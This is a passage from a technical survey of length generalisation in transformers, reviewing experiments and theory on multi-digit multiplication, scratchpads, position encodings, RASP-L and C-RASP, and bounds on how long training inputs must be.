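The experiments largely support this objection. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no length generalisation without hints with any encoding they used, and *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* notes that plain transformers still struggle to extend even binary addition without hints. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that position coupling requires a task with a known structure. In their study of sums of many numbers, they say that designing the scratchpad and the position numbers still depends heavily on intuition.

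Alignment is only part of the task, however. With the same hints and the same random training sums, models could handle long carries if they wrote the units first, but not if they wrote the leading digit first. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used identical hints in all their runs, yet some runs failed almost completely at 100 digits. The hints and position numbers contain no information about sums or carries, so the model has to use short examples to learn a rule for adding that also works on long ones.

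Help with the carry can also make a large difference. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a transformer with an added component that can keep track of the carry. Trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, it added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while a standard transformer scored 0% at 100 digits. The added component gives the model a suitable form of memory, much as hints in the input help it align the digits.

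Despite this objection, the results are good evidence that a transformer can learn a rule from short sums and apply it across hundreds of digits, but weak evidence that it can discover from the sums alone which digits belong together. People rarely have to discover this either, because they learn to write the numbers in columns with the units lined up.

The gains are also limited. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that earlier work using hints, coupled positions, reversal and scratchpads reaches two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. The best position-coupling results reach five to seven times the training length, also with imperfect accuracy.

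The same objection applies to padding numbers to a maximum length, which also supplies the alignment in advance.

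## Multiplication

To add two numbers, a model combines each digit with the one digit that has the same place value. To multiply them, it has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. For 23 × 47, this makes four digit products:

| | 7 units | 4 tens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 21 units | 12 tens |
| 2 tens | 14 tens | 8 hundreds |

The digit products add up to 21 units, 14 + 12 = 26 tens and 8 hundreds. The 21 units give a units digit of 1 and carry 2. Adding the carry makes 28 tens, which give a tens digit of 8 and carry 2. That makes 10 hundreds, which give a hundreds digit of 0 and carry 1, so the answer is 1081.

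The method for multiplying two numbers is the same at any length. If digits are numbered from the right, starting at 0, the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other belongs to place i + j. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for digit k of the answer. All the products for which i + j = k are added to the carry from place k − 1, the last digit of the total becomes digit k, and the rest is carried.

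In long multiplication of two n-digit numbers, the number of digit products to add in each place rises from one in the units to n in the middle, then falls. The middle place has two products for 2-digit numbers and 20 for 20-digit numbers, whereas adding two numbers involves two digits per place at any length. The carries also grow with length. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, point out that the tens in 99 × 99 come to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so the carry is 17. When both numbers consist of n nines, the largest carry is 9n − 1, which is 179 for 20-digit numbers.

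Short addition problems contain every combination of two digits and a carry that appears in longer ones. When both factors in a multiplication can grow, longer problems produce column totals and carries that never occur in short ones. Keeping one factor at three digits makes the task much closer to addition, because each column then has at most three products of digits and a carry of at most 26.

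A high score on long products is not always evidence of length generalisation, because the training data may have included products of the same length. Shen and colleagues' padded models, for example, multiplied 12-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 15 digits. In other experiments, one factor exceeds its training length while the other stays short. Only a few studies test models with both factors longer than in training.

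### Padding does not fix the distances

Padding to a maximum length N helps less with multiplication than with addition. In padded, reversed sums, the matching digits are always N and 2N + 1 positions back. In a product with the same layout, the distances vary with the digits being multiplied. The model predicts digit k of the answer from position 2N + 2 + k. To use the product of digit i of the first number and digit j of the second, where i + j = k, it has to attend 2N + 1 + j positions back for the first digit and N + i positions back for the second.

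These distances depend on i and j. If the training numbers have at most five digits, i and j never exceed 4, and the model never has to look back more than N + 4 positions to find a non-zero digit in the second number. Multiplying 20-digit numbers requires distances of up to N + 19. Padding still gives each place value a fixed position, but short examples no longer include all the distances needed for long ones.

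### Adding a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues trained encoder-only models to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. Relative positions, which had extended addition from five digits to 15, did not help with multiplication. With a three-digit multiplier, the models got no products right when the other number had six digits. With a two-digit multiplier, the best model got 16.9% right at six digits and 0% at seven.

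Relative position encodings did work when the answer needed only a fixed number of digit products. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each factor. When the models had to give only the last two digits of the product, one version was still 100% accurate on 35-digit numbers. For the last three digits, its accuracy fell from 82.6% at 20 digits to 3.9% at 35.

The researchers used priming to get full products of 35-digit numbers right, replacing 50 of the 5,000 numbers in the training set with 35-digit numbers. The model then reached nearly 100% accuracy on both 5 × 3-digit and 35 × 3-digit products. Fine-tuning a trained model on long products required about 1,000 long numbers, and the model lost its ability to multiply short ones.

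A small amount of priming was enough, but with fewer than 25 long numbers among the 5,000, the model did not learn the long products. Reaching six digits took about 10 primed numbers, and reaching 35 digits took about 50. Larger training sets needed more primed numbers, but these made up a smaller share of the set: 30 in 1,000, 70 in 10,000 and 100 in 100,000.

Priming achieves less than generalising from short examples alone, because the model has then trained on 35-digit numbers. The result shows only that a model needs few long examples. The figure of "50 examples" also understates how much long data the model saw, since each long number appeared with many different three-digit multipliers, and the model trained on 75,000 long products over 1,500 passes.

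The primed models also failed to generalise between lengths. A model primed only with 35-digit numbers did not learn to multiply numbers of 6 to 34 digits, and a model primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. To exceed 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35, a model needed 500 primed numbers spread across those lengths. These models had probably not learned a general procedure, since one that worked for 34 and 36 digits would also work for 35. Right-padding may have contributed, because it moves the units digit to a different position for each length.

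### Positions for the short factor

Sabbaghi and colleagues got multiplication to generalise to longer inputs without any long training examples by changing the position encoding. Their encoder-only model receives the short factor, then the multiplication sign, then the long factor with pad tokens on its left. It writes each answer digit at the position of the matching digit of the long factor.

In this layout, relative positions suit the long factor, because with a three-digit multiplier each answer digit depends mainly on the long factor's digit at the same position and the two to its right. They suit the multiplier less well, because its digits play the same role in calculating every answer digit, but their relative distance changes each time. If the long factor has 20 places, the multiplier's units digit is 21 positions to the left when the model works out the units of the answer, 20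 for the tens and 19 for the hundreds.

The researchers therefore gave each digit of the multiplier its own learned vector, which stays the same regardless of the position the model attends from. They call this uniform positional encoding and use relative positions for the rest of the input. After training on 5 × 3-digit products, the model kept 90% of its original accuracy when the long factor had 16 digits. A model with only relative positions did not generalise, and adding training examples with zeros appended to the long factor did not raise its accuracy to the same level.

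The researchers describe the result as generalisation from five digits to 20, but accuracy dropped at 20. As in their addition experiment, the likely cause is that a 20-digit number fills the full width, leaving no pad tokens after the operation sign. They again used longer problems to choose which saved version of the model to report.

### Writing out the steps

Hou and colleagues reached much longer numbers by letting a decoder-only model write its working. The researchers call their scratchpads of slightly altered copies Turing Programs, after the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. For 4324 × 135, the steps are:

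| Digits left | Digit × 135 | With the carry | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4324 | 4 × 135 = 540 | 540 | 54 | 0 |
| 432 | 2 × 135 = 270 | 324 | 32 | 40 |
| 43 | 3 × 135 = 405 | 437 | 43 | 740 |
| 4 | 4 × 135 = 540 | 583 | 58 | 3740 |
| none | 0 | 58 | 5 | 83740 |
| none | 0 | 5 | 0 | 583740 |

In the scratchpad, a letter replaces the last remaining digit to mark it as in use. The model then removes that digit, so the next one is always at the end of the number. The model therefore doesn't have to count positions, and most of the remaining work is copying, which suits its position encoding, Hard-ALiBi.

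After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the models multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit numbers with 97.1% accuracy and by three-digit numbers with 96.8%. Each line of working repeats the remaining digits and the answer so far, so the working for a 100-digit number is roughly 12,000 tokens long.

The method also depends on the second factor being short, because each line contains a complete product, such as 4 × 135, that the model has to produce in one step. Training can cover the 10,000 such products for second factors of up to three digits. With a 20-digit second factor, each line would itself be a long multiplication.

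With position coupling, transformers can generalise to longer values of one factor without a scratchpad. Cho and colleagues report that models trained to multiply two-digit numbers by numbers of up to 40 digits generalised to multiplying them by numbers of 100 digits or more. Their attempt to generalise to longer values of both factors needed a scratchpad.

### When both factors grow

The scratchpad of Cho and colleagues splits a product into parts that each involve only a few digits. For 37 × 925 = 34225, the full text is:

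`37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243`

All the numbers after the first equals sign are written with their digits reversed. The model first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the 5, which gives 185, 74 and 333. It then adds these, shifting each one place further than the last, so the running totals are 185, 185 + 740 = 925 and 925 + 33300 = 34225.

Each step in the first part needs only four digits, however long the factors are. Suppose the model is multiplying 37 by 5 and writing the answer, 185, in reverse. It has written 5 and 8 and needs the last digit. The previous step multiplied 3 by 5 to get 15, but the model wrote 8, so the incoming carry must have been 3. The total was therefore 18, and the next digit is the carry of 1. The incoming carry never exceeds 8, so it can always be worked out from the product and the last written digit. The second part adds two numbers at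 a time.

The model still has to find the right digits, and each token gets three position numbers to help it:

- One number links each digit of 37 to the digits in the same place of the three partial products. The 7 has the same number as the 5, 4 and 3 that begin `581`, `470` and `333`.
- Another links each digit of 925 to the partial product it creates and to the running total that adds that product. The 5 has the same number as `581` and `58100`.
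- The last gives the place value in the final answer. It starts at the units for `581`, at the tens for `470` and at the hundreds for `333`, which supplies the shift.

The researchers trained six-layer models on factors of 1 to 10 digits. The median exact match over four runs was at least 78.55% for all problems with up to 20 digits in the first factor and up to 15 in the second. A 20 × 15-digit problem takes about 870 tokens after the first equals sign, compared with about 330 for the largest training problem. An exact match of 78.55% over 870 tokens corresponds to roughly one error per 3,600 tokens if errors are independent.

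Both the written steps and the position numbers mattered. Models with the same scratchpad but either FIRE or no position encoding had some success multiplying two 12-digit factors and failed on longer ones. Without the scratchpad, models could not multiply reliably even at the trained lengths, whichever encoding they used, although those with position coupling generalised weakly when one factor was short. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn the individual steps from short examples, but, as with addition, the researchers supplied the procedure and the alignment.

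### Training on the model's own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses standard models with no position encoding and no special markers. The researchers train a model on short problems with correct answers. The model then answers slightly longer problems, and the researchers add those answers, right or wrong, to its training data. They repeat this with longer problems each time.

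For some tasks, this works without checking the answers. Models that started with additions of up to 16 digits in reversed format reached 100 digits almost without error, and models that started with strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy and reverse strings of more than 120 digits. Addition with the leading digit first was less stable, and the models collapsed after a few rounds unless the researchers removed suspiciously short answers. With that filter, models that started at 10 digits were still over 98% accurate at 70 digits.

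The multiplication models wrote out partial products and running totals, and started with factors of up to five digits. Moving straight to two six-digit factors worked poorly, so training lengthened one factor at a time, starting from 6 × 1 digits. Without filtering, accuracy on 6 × 6-digit products was 13.7% after seven rounds. The models often left out steps, and each round trained them on mistakes from the previous one.

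The researchers used two filters that do not require the correct answer:

- **Length:** discard any answer more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest in its batch, since short answers usually lack a step.
- **Agreement:** train five models with different random seeds and keep an answer only if at least four of them give it.

The agreement test works because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the five models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the test were right. With both filters, the models were nearly perfect on problems up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds. With a better schedule, they reached perfect accuracy on 10 × 10 digits after 19 rounds.

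Whether this counts as length generalisation depends on what "seen in training" means. The final models had already trained on problems of the test lengths. However, they weren't given correct answers to those problems, whereas Jelassi and colleagues supplied correct answers in priming. The models first had to solve some problems just beyond their training length, and the filters then had to select enough of the correct answers. Lee and colleagues describe the process as an automated form of priming.

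### What ordinary training fails to learn

Each of these methods gives the model written steps, special positions or long examples. Bai and colleagues investigated why models do so badly without this help, using the smallest case they found where ordinary training fails. They trained a two-layer decoder-only transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, all in reversed format, to write the answer directly. It got less than 1% of answers completely right, although about 81% of digits were correct. A 12-layer model did no better.

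The same two-layer model reached 100% when trained with a different method, called implicit chain of thought. Training starts with the intermediate steps written out and removes a few of their tokens in each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remain. The final model writes no steps, so a two-layer transformer can represent four-digit multiplication. Ordinary training must therefore fail because it doesn't find a solution that the model can represent.

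During ordinary training, the model quickly learned the highest digit and the two lowest digits of the eight-digit answer, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. To see which inputs mattered, the researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. The lower digits of the factors affect the middle digits of the answer through products and carries, but the middle digits responded properly to them only in the successful model.

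In the successful two-layer model, heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position. The second layer then collected the products needed to compute the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training settles on a solution without these long-range connections and cannot improve it in small steps.

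To test this explanation, they trained a model without written steps but also required it to predict, at each answer digit, the total of the products and the incoming carry. Its accuracy rose to 99%. This is strong evidence that information about those totals was what had been missing, but the extra training target also gives the model much of the method.

The explanation covers only 4 × 4-digit multiplication and does not directly extend to longer numbers. Ordinary training does not always fail. Shen and colleagues' larger model learned 5 × 5-digit products directly when the numbers were padded and the product was reversed, and Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95%. Shen and colleagues' training data included shorter factors, which may have let the model build up from products with few terms. A model trained only on four-digit factors cannot learn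 this way.

### Multiplying on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these long-range connections come from how researchers present the problem. When both numbers are written on one line, digits that must be combined can be far apart. On paper, people write the partial products under one another, so each step involves only neighbouring digits.

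Wei uses binary numbers and writes all the digit products in a grid, like the table for 23 × 47 at the start of this section. Products for the same place lie along a diagonal. At each step, every value moves one cell along its diagonal towards the first column, where the values for each place accumulate. Each cell of that column keeps a remainder of 0 or 1 and passes any carry to the next place.

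The values stay small because each place receives at most one new product per step. A cell in the first column holds a remainder, a carry and a new product, each at most 1, so its value never exceeds 3, even for very long numbers. The model never has to add up a long list of products at once, and short examples can contain every case. The running totals in Cho and colleagues' scratchpad serve the same purpose.

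A network with 321 parameters learns the rule for one step, which updates each cell from the 3 × 3 block around it. The program repeats this step until nothing changes. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,230 decimal digits). The network multiplied every test pair correctly, with 200 pairs for each length up to 16 bits and 50 for each longer one. At 4,096 bits, it took 4,106 steps. All ten training runs with this size of network succeeded.

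Part of this success comes from the setup. The grid already contains the digit products in the right arrangement, so the network only learns to move them, add them and carry. Training also supplies the correct result of every step, which helps more than a correct final answer would. The tests cover only binary numbers, and Wei notes that decimal carries would involve more cases. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the number of cell updates grows with the cube of the length.

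The comparison with other networks weakens the claim that the one-line layout causes the failure. Wei trained transformers with about 6,600 parameters on the same grid and the same single steps. They learned the steps perfectly at the trained sizes but failed completely when repeating them on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention weights depending on the number of cells, so that a pattern learned on a small grid changes on a large one. The network therefore needed both a suitable layout and a restriction to neighbouring cells.

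The two explanations are compatible. A middle digit of the answer depends on all the lower digits of both factors in any layout, and Bai and colleagues show that direct training can fail to learn this dependence. Wei shows that a model does not have to connect all those digits at once if it can pass information along in small steps.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies a similar restriction to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a pretrained model that handles images and text. The model works on a picture of a sheet of digits and sees only three cells at a time. At each step, it outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and a program writes them down and moves the view. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 steps. Addition, multiplication and the other operations involve only 2,446 different views, and Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them.

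With this design, long numbers need no separate test. Mohsenvand proves, using the proof checker Lean, that a model that is right on every view that can occur follows the procedure without error at any length. The model was right on all 2,446 such views. The surrounding program, which finds the digits, must also be correct.

A second theorem covers models whose input also includes their earlier steps, as in an ordinary scratchpad. For any finite set of tests, some such model passes them all but fails on a longer problem.

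### Large language models

Language models do much worse when they have to answer immediately. Bolton and colleagues tested small open models this way, without training them on the task. The table gives the results for one of the weaker models, Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

| Digits in the factors | Most products in one place | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 × 3 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 × 4 | 2 | 11.6% |
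| 3 × 3 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3 × 4 | 3 | 0.8% |

Accuracy was more than four times higher on 2 × 4-digit problems than on 3 × 3-digit problems, although both have six digits in total. This would be expected if the number of products per place matters more than the length of the text, but the result comes from only one model. When the best-studied model, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was usually close, with an average relative error of 1.1%. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, which suggests that the model had partly worked it out.

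Larger models raise the limit by a digit or two. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even the leading ones cannot do five-digit multiplication.

Models can multiply much more accurately when they write out their reasoning. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 14.2% on multiplication with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning, judged on the first 15 significant digits. In 2026, Mohsenvand tested newer models on products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems per length and up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

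| Model | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers | All problems, including sums of 10 to 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | all correct at every length | 217 of 220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | all correct at every length | 216 of 220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | all correct at every length | 207 of 220 |

These three models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A calculator would have got those right, so the models probably worked out their answers in text. Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 problems right, and most of their failures happened because they ran out of tokens on long sums and products. Each length had only 20 problems, so a model with a perfect score at one length could still have an error rate of up to about 14% at that length.

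These results show that current models can multiply two 20-digit numbers, which are far longer than most numbers in text, if they can write out their working. The results do not measure length generalisation, because the companies do not publish their training data, which may include many worked products of 20-digit numbers.

A model that still makes mistakes on long calculations may have the right procedure. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over the length of a task and cause a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the size of the errors and one for the number of ways to go wrong. It predicts nearly perfect accuracy on short problems and a decline as problems get longer. They tested it on three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts for eight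 repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal. It fitted most of the results well, but failed completely in one case. A formula that assumes each token has the same independent chance of error fitted poorly.

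## What the tasks have in common and where they differ

In copying and reversal, each output symbol depends on one input symbol. Each digit of a sum depends on two digits and a carry, and each digit of a product depends on a number of digits that grows with the length of the factors. The table compares the four tasks for a decoder-only model that receives unpadded inputs of n symbols or digits, with the units digit first in arithmetic.

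| Task | What the model must find for each output symbol | What changes as n grows | Do steps build on earlier steps? | Help in the most successful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | one symbol, n positions back | the distance; repeated sequences become more common | only to keep track of the place | short-range attention heads, a row-and-column layout, or matching position numbers |
| Reversal | one symbol, 2k − 1 positions back for the kth | the largest distance | only to keep track of the place | matching or randomised position numbers |
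| Addition | two digits and a carry | the distances and the longest carry chain | yes, through the carry | units first, with matching markers or position numbers |
| Multiplication | up to n pairs of digits and a carry | the distances, the number of pairs and the size of the carry | yes | written partial products with matching position numbers, or some long examples |

Padding inputs to a maximum length avoids the problem of new distances between tokens in copying, in reversal of the whole padded width, and in addition with all the numbers in reversed format, but not in multiplication.

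Most of the models that generalised far beyond their training length could locate the right symbols without having been trained on the exact distance between them. In arithmetic, they could usually do this because a program had marked the digits that belong together. When copying random letters, models could locate the right symbols from the letters alone.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* (2025) proves, for an idealised model of attention, that length generalisation occurs if each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. This theory distinguishes addition from multiplication, because the number of digits needed per step grows with length only in multiplication. It also fits the scratchpads for multiplication, which reduce each step to a few digits. It does not by itself explain why models could copy strings of distinct symbols but not strings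 made from only two symbols, since each output symbol depends on a single input symbol in both cases and the tasks differ in how hard that symbol is to find.

### RASP-L

RASP-L, the language used in the conjecture of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, is a restricted form of RASP that addresses this second difficulty. A program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length, whose last entry is the predicted next token. Each line either applies one rule to every entry or performs a lookup that imitates attention. In a lookup, each position compares its query with the keys at its own and earlier positions. It selects the positions where the key and query have a given relation, such as equality, and takes the average, minimum or maximum of the values there. Programs have no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

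The program for AND, the task that contradicted the min-degree account, has one line:

`kqv(x, full(x, 0), full(x, 0), equals, default=1)`

The keys are the input bits x, and `full(x, 0)` is a sequence of zeros, which serves as both the queries and the values. Each position therefore searches for a 0 among the bits so far. If it finds one, it returns the average of the selected values, which is 0. Otherwise it returns the default, 1. For the input 1 1 0 1, this gives:

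| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | none | none | 3 | 3 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last output is 0, which is correct because the bits are not all 1. The same line works for 20 bits or 2,000.

The main restriction in RASP-L is that a program can't add, subtract or halve position numbers, although it can check which of two positions comes first, or step forwards or backwards by one position. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues argue that a transformer has no natural way to represent positions that allows such arithmetic at every length. Position vectors that let a model find the middle of a 20-token input may not let it find the middle of a 50-token input. Other numbers in a program must also stay within a fixed range.

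The conjecture is that a decoder-only transformer is likely to generalise in length on a task if three conditions hold:

1. **Realisability:** a single transformer can predict the correct next token at every input length.
2. **Simplicity:** a short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. **Diversity:** the training data rule out every shorter program that gives wrong answers on other inputs.

Behind this is a stronger idea, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

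### How well the conjecture fits

The conjecture is consistent with the difference in results between copying unique and repeated symbols, and with the finding that index hints and reversed answers help with addition. It also held on two tasks outside the table. Sorting has a one-line program, and models trained on lists with a maximum length of 35 or more sorted lists of 50 numbers well. Finding the most common symbol in a string also has a short program, and models trained on strings of only 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60, where there were 52 possible answers.

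Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also predicted that writing out steps in a scratchpad should help only if each step has a simpler program than the original task. For the task of finding the most common symbol, they designed a scratchpad that looks natural to people but has no short program. Models trained with it learned more slowly and gave worse final answers than models trained without a scratchpad.

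They did not test reversal or multiplication, but the rules suggest what to expect. A short program can reverse a string of distinct symbols by matching their content, but if the string uses only two symbols, the program would have to calculate positions. Multiplication without written steps should be harder still, because finding which digits in places i and j contribute to place k of the answer requires checking that i + j = k, which is arithmetic with positions. The total in each place also grows with length and eventually exceeds any fixed range. Jelassi and colleagues' models did fail on longer products, which fits this expectation, although those models were encoder-only and the conjecture covers only decoder-only ones.

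The conjecture doesn't account for the effect of position coupling. Coupling positions leaves the tokens of ordinary zero-padded addition unchanged, so the shortest program that works on the tokens alone is also unchanged, yet it took models from poor generalisation to 200-digit sums. The conjecture describes tasks, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used learned absolute positions in their main experiments, so it doesn't predict which other encoding will help.

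*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* acknowledges that its account cannot predict how far a model will generalise or how diverse its training data must be. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably infeasible in general. Since RASP-L lacks a full formal definition, it is also hard to prove that a task has no short program.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is a precisely defined programming language. Its basic operation counts how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition. A program can compare these counts and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing the two counts. An attention head can do something similar by giving every position equal weight, so that its output is the share of positions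 that satisfy the condition.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) give a program that checks whether brackets match and are never more than four deep. In words, it does the following:

1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets.
2. Check that this difference has stayed between 0 and 4 throughout.
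3. Check that it is 0 at the end.

For `(())`, the differences are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the program accepts the string. For `())(`, they are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the second check fails. Parity has no C-RASP program, because comparing counts can show that a number has passed a threshold but can't show whether a number of any size is even.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected such programs to learning. They studied decoder-only transformers with learned absolute positions or none, and replaced ordinary training with an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner:

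1. considers every transformer with room for n tokens that is right on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens;
2. gives each one a complexity score, which rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the parameters and the strength of attention based on position alone;
3. chooses one whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The theorem concerns Limit Transformers, which have unlimited room for tokens but can use position in only two ways. Their position vectors repeat after a fixed number of places, and they can favour tokens at particular distances, up to a fixed maximum. They can tell odd places from even ones or look three places back, but they cannot look n places back when n keeps growing. If a Limit Transformer can compute the task, then for all large enough n, the transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens,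 twice the training length. The converse also holds if the complexity scores stay below some limit. Limit Transformers can compute every task that has a C-RASP program.

The proof works because limited complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong one eventually fails on some training input, so only correct ones remain.

The last part of the complexity score penalises unwanted attention between positions that never occur together in training. Sabbaghi and colleagues identified this fault when they used zeros to shift short sums. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialisation has a similar effect in wide networks.

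The transformer must also work wherever the input starts within its context. Otherwise, training may never update the vectors for later positions. This is why learned absolute positions failed on Singh and colleagues' shift task, even though a Limit Transformer can look three places back, as the task requires.

C-RASP also assumes a fixed set of symbols, but longer strings of distinct symbols need a larger alphabet, and longer sums need more index hints. Kraus and colleagues therefore use an extension, C\*-RASP, which has a similar guarantee when the alphabet grows with input length.

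These results do not apply directly to numbers padded to a maximum length. The theorem compares shorter inputs with longer ones, but padding gives a three-digit sum and a 20-digit sum the same number of tokens. The learner must also train on every input up to the training length, which with padding would include the long sums that training was supposed to leave out.

### How long training inputs must be

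Huang and colleagues prove that training on long enough inputs will work, but they don't establish how long the inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives a sufficient length for a learner that tries possible rules, simplest first, and keeps the first one that fits every training string. If the rule is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has c internal states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. A machine for parity needs two states, one for even and one for odd, so this learner needs strings of up to two symbols.

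Transformers have so much trouble with parity because their training does not rank rules by the number of states. For C-RASP programs, which are closer to what transformers compute, the required lengths are very different:

| What the learner must identify | Training length that is enough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with c states | 2c − 2 | *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* |
| A one-layer C-RASP program with precision T | proportional to T² | *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* |
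| A restricted two-layer C-RASP program with K heads | T to a power proportional to K | *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* |
| Any C-RASP program with two or more layers | no computable limit | Yang and colleagues |
| A fixed-precision transformer | exponential in the size of its program | Yang and colleagues |
| A context-free grammar | no computable limit | *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* |

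Here T measures the size of the whole numbers in the program. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building nested structures, such as those of programming languages.

"No computable limit" means that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the rule. Such an algorithm would make it possible to check whether two rules always agree, by comparing them on every string up to that length. No algorithm can do this check for context-free grammars. Yang and colleagues prove the same for C-RASP by translating equations into programs. Each program accepts at least one string if and only if its equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

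This result concerns the worst case. Some C-RASP programs need impossibly long training strings, but majority does not. In practice, a fixed limit on numerical precision also makes the problem more manageable. Yang and colleagues prove that for transformers with fixed precision, an exponential training length is always enough and sometimes necessary.

In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Training on 30 digits allowed some generalisation to 60 digits. Increasing the number of examples beyond a certain point made little difference.

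*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves bounds on length generalisation for Limit Transformers with one or two layers. The proofs replace a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on the model. For example, if a model gives equal attention to every symbol, a string of 10,000 symbols with 6,000 a's has the same average as a string of ten symbols with six a's. If two models agree on all short strings, and each long string has a short equivalent that works for both models, they must nearly agree on long strings too.

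For one layer with limited precision, they prove that a training length of the order of the larger of these two numbers is enough:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L the size of the parameters, Δ the number of places after which the position vectors repeat, s the number of different symbols, τ the greatest distance at which position affects attention, and ε the allowed error. Doubling s multiplies the second expression by 64, and doubling τ multiplies it by four. The training length actually needed may be far shorter, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which features of a task increase it.

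### Parity with few ones

Parity seems to contradict the theory when the number of ones is limited. For strings with at most 50 ones, a C-RASP program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings, but they fail to do so.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* explains this by the number of training strings the learner needs. It describes long strings compactly, for example by writing a thousand a's as "a × 1,000", and proves that training on strings with short descriptions is enough. The number of these strings grows exponentially with the size of the program. It is exponential in k for parity with at most k ones, but grows only as a power of k for checking whether there are more than k ones. In experiments, tasks of the second kind generalised much better. These numbers are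 upper limits, so they are consistent with the failure on parity but do not prove that parity needs so many strings.

### A few long strings or many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) calculate both the number and the length of training strings that their generalisation guarantee requires. They study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. As such a model reads a string, its internal state changes a limited number of times and never returns to an earlier one. Let C be an upper limit on how many changes of state it can take before the learned model and the correct one give different answers. If the training strings are shorter than C, the proof gives no guarantee, however many there are.

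The number of strings required at length C is of the order of sᶜ, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Making the strings s times longer reduces this number by a factor of at least sᶜ/2. With two symbols and C = 20, lengthening the strings from 20 to 40 symbols reduces the number required about 500,000-fold.

For example, in one of their tasks the model must detect whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. With a 15-letter alphabet, only about three in a million random 15-letter strings contain every letter, compared with 78% of random 60-letter strings. A training set of the shorter strings would therefore contain almost no positive examples.

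In experiments, models trained on longer strings needed far fewer examples to do well at five times the training length. More complex tasks required longer strings and more of them, while the size of the network mattered little. The researchers counted only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Their formulas contain constants too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

Their argument helps explain why the choice of short sums mattered so much in addition. Long carries are rare in random short sums, so adding more of these sums is an inefficient way to teach long carries. Priming also relies on a few long examples, but these are as long as the test problems, whereas Henry and colleagues always tested on longer strings.

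### Two ways to sort

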